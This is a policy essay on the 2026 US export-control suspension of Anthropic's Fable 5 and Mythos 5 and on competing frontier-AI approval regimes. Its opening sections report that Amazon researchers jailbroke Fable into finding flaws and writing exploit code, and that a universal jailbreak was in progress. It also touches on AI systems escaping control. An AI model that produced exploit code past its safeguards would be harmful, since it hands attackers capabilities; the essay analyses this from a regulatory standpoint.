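Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The Miami Herald reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it.

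At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

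Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 in total according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable returned on 1 July.

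### Amazon's warning and Anthropic's reply

The warning came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary and other officials that this could help attackers. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026), which relays that report from other outlets, mentions a second possible cause of the order. A few days before it, a leading tester at Britain's AI Security Institute said his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

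An official who heard both reports on 12 June couldn't know whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first sign of a general failure. A general failure would have been serious because, without its safeguards, Fable is in effect Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said that the flaws the bypass revealed were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on these grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same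 standard were applied to every developer.

After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the one piece of attack code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on public models, and the government has published nothing that contradicts them. The tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. They don't rule out a worse bypass, and Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

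### How Anthropic got its models back

The company regained access by negotiating and by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The company reports that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found. But the classifier also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests than before, which then go to an older model. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the safeguards before and after this change and found both versions extraordinarily strong.

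In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases, 9to5Mac reports. Anthropic offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power to run their tests. Protocols for future releases can't make Fable any safer, so at least part of the agreement was a bargain over later models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

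The public learned little about the government's reasons. Lutnick's announcement cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it. He didn't publish the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier removed a real danger or officials had concluded that there was never much of one.

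The dispute led Anthropic to start drafting, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a severity scale for judging future jailbreaks. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily someone could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure. A government could adopt such a scale and announce the score at which it would suspend a model, but it should have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

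### What Anthropic could have done instead

Anthropic could have applied for the licence. Export rules generally allow up to 90 days for a decision before the case goes to the president, and a licence of this kind normally names the recipients. Such a licence could work for 100 power companies and banks, but not for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The export regulations also have an appeal procedure, which appears to cover a letter like Lutnick's. Anyone directly harmed by an administrative action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. He must decide within a "reasonable time", and his decision is final. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless he agrees to suspend it. No separate body hears the case, so this is a reconsideration rather than an appeal. It was also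 unlikely to succeed, because the Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, would have had to overrule Lutnick, his boss.

Going to court would have been difficult too. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the "arbitrary" or "capricious" test. The exemption also weakens the protection that companies gained from *Loper Bright*, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies could still bring two kinds of claim.

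A court can still stop an official who acts entirely outside the law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to think that Lutnick did. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if it amounts to a "release". Someone who types a question to Fable never sees its weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

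The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, so letting them use it gradually gives the technology away. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. That argument is harder to apply to a Canadian programmer. Lutnick's letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted people from everywhere.

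These are respectable arguments, but the standard is very high. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The challenger has to show that the agency violated a specific statutory prohibition, and a debatable reading of "release" probably isn't enough.

Anthropic could have argued that the order violated the Constitution. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). The president had ordered a company with Chinese owners to sell its wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon, and the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision. A federal appeals court in Washington still ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have asked for the same. If it had won, it would have received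 reasons and a hearing, but not necessarily its model back. It could also have argued that the government was punishing it for its views, as it had already done with some success against the Defense Department, but it would have needed evidence of Lutnick's motives.

Anthropic used none of these routes, which was probably wise commercially. It had its models back before a court was likely to rule, and it will need the government's goodwill for its next model.

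### Legion's lawsuit

The only known challenge came from Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, which sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, because a small company that loses the best model for a few weeks may never catch up with its competitors. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

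Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and block it while the case was pending. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion accused the government of exceeding. One was the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export decisions are largely exempt. Another was an emergency powers law that protects the free flow of "informational materials", but Lutnick had relied on a different law without that protection. That left the claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act itself.

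Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the controls, so no judge ruled on it, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. As with the encryption rules in the 1990s, the government eased its position before a court could settle the question, so it can make the same legal argument again.

### GPT-5.6

In late June, while Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). OpenAI agreed because it saw the limit as a path to a public launch.

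OpenAI made its objections public. Altman wrote to staff that approval of individual customers was "not our preferred long term model". On 26 June OpenAI added that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Limit New AI Model Releases To Trump-Approved Users*. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted a gradual release partly because other tools might make the model more dangerous than its tests suggested. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

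Asking before the launch caused far less disruption than switching off a model that people already relied on. But because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no order for anyone to challenge. A hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 but wasn't among the 20 had no official refusal to appeal. It was also unclear whom to ask, since the request had come from the White House and the Fable order from the Commerce Department. Gold found that AI companies were unsure who was in charge. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written an AI bill, said the arrangement had no law, process or oversight.

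### The review framework since August

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that it doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of CNBC's report. Both statements can be true in a narrow sense, because choosing a model's first customers isn't the same as approving its release, though the difference matters little to a developer that fears the consequences of refusing.

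The agencies finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself isn't classified, but the White House hasn't published it. She writes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta hadn't seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have seen an early draft but not the final text. Semafor also points out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it couldn't read.

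OpenAI put Astra through the review before releasing it in September, and Altman called the process "productive". Little else is known about how the review works. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place, according to CBS News, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers have delayed or changed a release. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is much harder to justify secrecy about the deadlines or the consequences of failing.

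The government has shown that it can publish guidance. In October the NSA and two other agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling AI systems that escape their limits during training or testing. Under one of these, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should start or resume work only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment, which leaves the decision with the developer.

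Meanwhile the Commerce Department's testing centre, one of the few public bodies able to check a developer's claims, has become weaker. According to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story from November, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports. Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention. Those ties could also make it harder for staff to report a result the White House doesn't like.

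The review was still voluntary in mid-November, when MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* described a new bill that would make it compulsory.

### Judging the interventions

| Test | Fable and Mythos order | GPT-5.6 preview | Framework since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An export statute, used in a new way | None cited; OpenAI consented | An executive order that disclaims licensing |
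| Threshold | None stated | None stated | Set, but classified |
| Evidence | A report of one bypass, passed on verbally | A view that the model matched Mythos | Government tests, usually unpublished |
| Notice | None | Before the launch | Up to 30 days' access before partners |
| Reasons | None at first, then one phrase | Only general statements | No duty to publish any |
| Time | 18 days, with no end date set | About two weeks, with no end date set | A 30-day limit |
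| Appeal | Reconsideration by a subordinate; narrow court claims | Nothing formal to appeal against | No rights enforceable in court |

The framework improves on the June interventions mainly by having a threshold and a time limit. It adds no remedy for a developer or a member of the public who thinks a decision was wrong.

The case for acting fast on 12 June is better than the table suggests. Fable was already publicly available, and an attack can't be undone. The warning came from a company with the skill to recognise a real problem and a commercial interest in selling the model. Anthropic had spent months telling Washington how dangerous Mythos could be, so officials had reason to take a failure of the safeguards seriously. The statute expressly allows the government to impose interim controls by letter, without first publishing a rule. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able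 to block unsafe deployments, and its safeguards and cooperation with government testers were stronger afterwards.

Critics can first argue that the order fitted the danger badly. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order restricted only foreigners. In practice it affected everyone, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. Lutnick also restricted Mythos, which vetted defenders were using with fewer safeguards by design, so a gap in Fable's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos away from them.

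The order also received little review. Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). But the clause on interim controls concerns technologies that an interagency process has identified as essential to national security. If no such process had covered models like Fable, the department may have skipped a required step. In a letter on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) had already questioned this "significant new application" of export powers.

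Retaliation is possible, since the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, but the comparison with OpenAI doesn't prove it. Officials also restricted GPT-5.6 when they thought it was about as capable. They asked OpenAI for the restriction instead of threatening prosecution, but GPT-5.6 wasn't yet on the market and nobody had reported a bypass.

An invented calculation shows how the same order could be right at first and wrong later. Suppose that each day without Fable costs $20 million and that, if its safeguards had failed completely, each day online would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion attack, or $100 million in expected harm. Switching the model off is worthwhile if the chance of a complete failure is above 20 per cent. On the first evening, after seeing Amazon's report and the British warning, an official might reasonably have put that chance at 25 per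 cent. Once testers had found that much weaker models could do the same things, it might have fallen to 5 per cent. Each further day offline would then have cost $20 million to avoid $5 million in expected harm.

A suspension of a few days was therefore defensible given what the government knew, even under a law that fitted the case badly. Keeping it in place for 18 days needed a justification that the government never published. Repeating Amazon's test on other public models would have taken days at most, so a one-week limit would have left enough time.

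## Choose an institution: the proposed designs compared

The Commerce Department could keep Fable offline for 18 days because no published rule set a time limit or specified what the department had to prove. Proposals for filling that gap differ most in what happens if nobody acts. Some keep a model off the market until an authority approves it, while others let the developer release it unless the government finds a reason to stop it.

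### The drug agency's model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials to test whether drugs work.

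Carpenter and Ezell studied how well an FDA for frontier models would work. Besides the uncertain harms and the difficulty of defining the product, they found two other reasons FDA-style approval fits AI poorly. First, AI risks can spread beyond the user. A drug mainly harms the person who takes it, so a trial can compare people who took it with people who didn't. But a model that helps attackers endangers people who have never used it, which leaves no unexposed group for comparison. Second, many parties shape an AI system. A drug company controls its pill and the label, but a cloud provider, an app developer and a customer can each change what a model can do.

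Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI badly, but that better tests and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of the problems. Risk that spreads beyond a product's users makes the tests harder to design, but it also strengthens the case for approval in advance, because those people never chose to use the product.

*Certified Safe* would require two permissions instead of one. Before training a model above a set amount of computing power, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities will develop and show that agreed security measures are in place. After training, the developer would need a deployment card listing the permitted conditions of use. The first permission is meant to address theft and dangerous internal use, which could happen before a check at release.

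The proposal acknowledges that a developer could use a model internally without permission, that nobody yet has reliable tests for every requirement, and that a computing threshold can miss small but dangerous models. It recommends improving the tests before any government adopts the scheme.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is stricter. The campaign group wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three licences:

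- a training licence for models that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations;
- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they add no significant capability.

The two thresholds reinforce each other, because a data centre just below the second would need more than three years to reach the first. But about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10^17 operations a second, so universities and ordinary companies would also need the compute licence.

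ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including superintelligence and AI that develops other AI. Leading developers already use their models for AI research, so the second ban would stop current work. A safety board could order a shutdown, and the regulator could delete a company's systems if it broke a ban. The proposal sets no time limit for decisions and offers no appeal, which is a serious omission given these powers.

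### Can a score carry the decision?

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes an AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which would replace much of a regulator's case-by-case judgement with fixed rules. The score applies to one use of a model in one place, and takes account of what actions the system can perform, who supervises it and how it can be shut down. An assessor rates the deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records.

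In high-risk uses, a deployment must reach the minimum on every measure. Despite its name, the method doesn't add these ratings into a single score. Suppose the minimum is 70, and a system gets 95 on four measures but only 40 on human control. Saparning's rule rejects the system because 40 is below the minimum. A rule that used the average, which is 84, would approve it even though people can't reliably switch it off.

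Requiring a system to pass all five measures leads to more wrong refusals. If an acceptable system has a 90 per cent chance of passing each measure, and the results are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five. Where safety is critical, the lower end of each rating's confidence interval must also pass, so the developer needs a lot of evidence.

Turning a risk into a rating out of 100 is harder to justify. Whoever designs the scale has to decide how much weight to give a small chance of a very large disaster, and a precise-looking rating can hide that judgement.

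The certificate is a better idea than the ratings. It would carry a digital signature, an expiry date and a link to a file of evidence that nobody could alter unnoticed. A hospital or insurer could check automatically whether the permission was still valid. An authority could decide in the ordinary way and then issue the certificate.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let developers release models without permission but give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to stop them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

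The largest developers would have to hire an independent, government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether, given the company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, this test would accept a 1 in 25 chance of a $1 trillion disaster in return for $50 billion in benefits, because the expected harm is only $40 billion. A fixed limit on risk would prevent such an approval. Developers would also choose their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors, although a verifier could lose its licence if the models it passed proved too risky.

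The emergency power works in four steps.

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. "Catastrophic" means that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict the model. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger leaves no time.
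3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding on the facts at that time.

Every order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. A developer has ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing and that the developer can then go to a federal court in Washington.

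These rules would have corrected most of the faults in the Fable order, but two weaknesses remain. The Secretary can appoint the hearing officer, so no independent person examines the case before it reaches court. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, not provisional ones, so an 18-day suspension could begin and end without any public explanation, although congressional committees would receive a copy of the order within three days.

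### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's proposed bill would give the decision to a federal judge in Washington, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The Commerce Department would have to ask the judge to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

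A company that lost its models to an unexplained order has an obvious interest in such a rule. The rule is still the best protection against retaliation in any of the US proposals, because federal judges have life tenure and don't answer to the Commerce Secretary. Its drawback is that the model stays in use until the judge acts. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but officials would first need to gather evidence to support a warning.

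Both bills define how severe a disaster must be but not how likely. A 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 51 people might both count as "foreseeable". Congress would therefore leave a cabinet secretary or a judge to set the probability threshold.

### Other proposals in Congress

A Senate draft might go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to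 Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Depending on what "unsafe" means, the power to block models could be a rarely used emergency measure or close to approval regulation.

Other bills would guarantee the government access to models. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes one that would make testing mandatory without requiring a licence. After the tests, the director of the NSA would share guidance with developers, who would decide how to act on it. The bill covers models based on what they can do, including what they could do after modification, so it would apply to a small model that is dangerous. A separate bill, for an AI Safety Board, provides for 45 days of access. Any such period needs a rule for what happens when it ends, because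 if the developer can then release the model regardless of the findings, the period only delays release.

Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license the companies themselves. Under her proposal, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would last ten years. Before release, high-risk systems would also need testing in isolated government facilities and then federal approval. Inspectors could order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company".

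Jayapal models her proposal on national banks, but an agency grants bank charters. A vote in Congress on each large company would give the decision a strong mandate but almost no protection from political pressure. A company could lose its charter because its chief executive had offended the majority, or keep it because of campaign donations.

### Prospects after the midterms

None of these proposals was law in December 2026. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

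*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will probably need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Associated Press reported in early December that lawmakers hadn't agreed whether a federal law should override state laws.

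The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of becoming law, because it has a full text and bipartisan support. It has 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't signed on to her changes. The new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors.

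Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, though Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Jayapal's charter proposal had a framework but no bill at the end of November. It is much less likely to pass, because it would also break up companies and put union representatives on boards.

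### Regimes already in force

**China** checks models before public launch. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Internal use is exempt. Under a national standard, companies test the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

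The last requirement is worth copying because it tests for wrong refusals as well as wrong answers. But the tests mostly concern what a model says, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". A pass mark of 90 per cent may be enough for rude remarks but would be far too low for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks. The authority is also not independent of the Communist Party, so a developer has little protection against being denied approval for political reasons.

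**The European Union** treats narrow products more strictly than general ones. The AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are still being phased in, requires a certifier or the developer itself to assess whether such a system conforms to the rules before it goes on sale. For frontier models, the Act relies on the European Commission's power to act after release. The practical reason for this difference is that a certifier can test a product that sorts job applications against its stated purpose, while a frontier model has no single purpose. As a result, the EU checks the models with the least predictable effects last. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, which makes a warning harder to ignore, but the Commission decides what to do.

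**Illinois** will rely on annual audits. A bad report can't stop a release, but it could alert the public, customers or a regulator with stronger powers. Audits are the easiest of these arrangements to adopt, but they do the least to prevent irreversible harm.

### An international veto

No national authority can stop a dangerous model in another country. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization as a partial remedy. It would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators met them. Member countries would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

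The organisation could therefore block a country's access to members' markets, but national regulators would still decide on each model. This is easier for governments to accept than inspectors who can overrule them, and it avoids sending every new version to an international committee. In aviation, countries can similarly restrict flights from states with poor safety oversight.

This veto is slow and blunt. Refusing to certify the United States because of one bad approval would also penalise the makers of thousands of safe products, so members would hesitate to do it. The arrangement also needs the largest markets to join. If the US and China both stayed out, the other members would have to give up leading AI products or break their own rule.

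### The designs side by side

| Design | Who decides, and when | Threshold | Time limit and default | Reasons and appeal | Insulation | Prospects in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug agency's model | Agency, before sale | Safety shown in required tests | Fixed review time; no sale without approval | Written faults; internal review, then court | Expert agency, partly dependent on fees | Poor in the US |
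| *Certified Safe* | Regulator, before training and before release | Requirements written for each model | No training or release without permission | Refusal can name the failed requirement | Depends on the statute | Poor until tests improve |
| ControlAI | Regulator and its board, from training onwards | Computing power and banned abilities | No time limit; no training without a licence | No appeal | Independent regulator with scientific advisers | Very poor in the US |
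| Authorisation Score | Certifier, before each use | Minimum on five measures | Certificate expires; no approval without required evidence | File records the basis | Rules fixed in advance | A research proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, at any stage | Imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90; release allowed unless stopped | Written reasons; hearing, then court | Weak until the case reaches court | Best of the US bills; under revision |
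| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Similar, from three causes | Release allowed unless a judge stops it | Court decision | Strong | Private draft |
| Senate draft | Government, before release | "Unsafe", not yet defined | Undecided | Challenge in federal court | Undecided | In negotiation |
| Mandatory access | NSA tests; developer decides | Dangerous ability | Release allowed | Guidance only | Weak, but no power to refuse | Not law |
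| Jayapal's charters | Congress or a new authority for companies; federal approval for high-risk systems | Safety shown in government tests | Ten-year charter; no business without one | To be settled in a bill | Weak for large companies | Framework only |
| China | Internet regulator, before public launch | Mainly acceptable content | No public launch without filing | Limited protection in practice | None from the party | In force |
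| EU | Certifier or developer before sale of high-risk systems; Commission after release of general models | Legal requirements; systemic risk | General models allowed unless restricted | Reasons; EU courts | Moderate | In force in stages |
| Illinois | Auditor, once a year | None that stops a release | Release allowed | Audit report | Outside auditor | Audits from 2028 |
| International organisation | Members certify countries | Minimum standards of oversight | Uncertified countries lose market access | To be settled by treaty | Depends on large states | Very poor |

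### One disputed finding under three designs

*This case is invented.* Government testers report that a new model broke into a simulated hospital network in 6 of 20 attempts. The developer replies that the testers had left a working password on the network, so the model only had to read it. Repeating the test will take 20 days.

**Under *Certified Safe***, the regulator refuses to issue a deployment card because the model failed a requirement on attacks. The model stays off the market during the second test. If that test is inconclusive, the developer still hasn't met the requirement and can't release the model.

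**Under the FRONTIER Act**, the developer doesn't need approval, so a refusal would take the form of a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary must conclude that the break-ins point to an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The order takes effect at once. If the developer immediately asks for a hearing, the Secretary must decide within 30 days, which leaves time to consider the second test. If that test is inconclusive, the Secretary has failed to justify the order and it should end.

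**Under Anthropic's draft**, the Commerce Department takes the finding to a judge, and the developer can release the model in the meantime. The judge has to decide whether the password explains the result, probably with help from an expert. If the judge waits for the second test, the public is exposed for 20 days. If that test is inconclusive, the model stays on the market.

| | *Certified Safe* | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
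|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure if the testers were right | None | None, if the order precedes release | Up to 20 days |
| Delay if the testers were wrong | About 20 days | Up to about 30 days | None, unless the judge orders a temporary halt |
| Result if nobody can tell | Model stays off the market | Model goes on the market | Model stays on the market |

The last row matters most, because cyber tests will often be inconclusive. *Certified Safe* has the better default for the first release of a model more capable than any before it, since nobody depends on the model yet and the harm could be irreversible. Once a model is in wide use, stopping it also hurts the people who rely on it, so it is fairer to make the government justify an order to stop it, as the FRONTIER Act does. A statute could use both rules, one for each stage.

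### Objections and replies

**Industry** groups mostly object to many different regulators. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may drive some services out of certain states. His association estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption, and it rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

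The point about small businesses is fair for rules that cover every chatbot, but it is a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act's main duties, which apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A large developer can probably afford to write two safety reports, but it can't easily comply if one state requires it to keep a record that another requires it to delete. Federal law should therefore settle direct conflicts between state laws first.

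Civil liberties advocates worry that a single standard would be weak. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections that states have developed and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

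Trahan has partly accepted this objection. The July bill would stop states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but her November summary would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is "more protective". A state might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. Comparing the laws duty by duty would solve that problem, because the state's reporting deadline could stand while the federal audit requirement replaced the state's weaker one.

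Safety advocates disagree. In a report carried by ArcaMax, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that a June draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the July bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. That request is easy to meet, and it is important because developers would have up to a year after the bill became law to publish their safety frameworks and complete their first audits. If the state laws ended on the first day, neither set of rules would apply in the meantime.

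Others think all of these designs would come too late. Irreplaceable, a campaign group, wants to halt frontier development, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, told Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. But unless developers stop voluntarily, Congress would first have to pass the pause, which would need the same votes and face the same president as that legislation. A short emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's would be easier to pass and could stop an individual model while Congress works on rules for approval.
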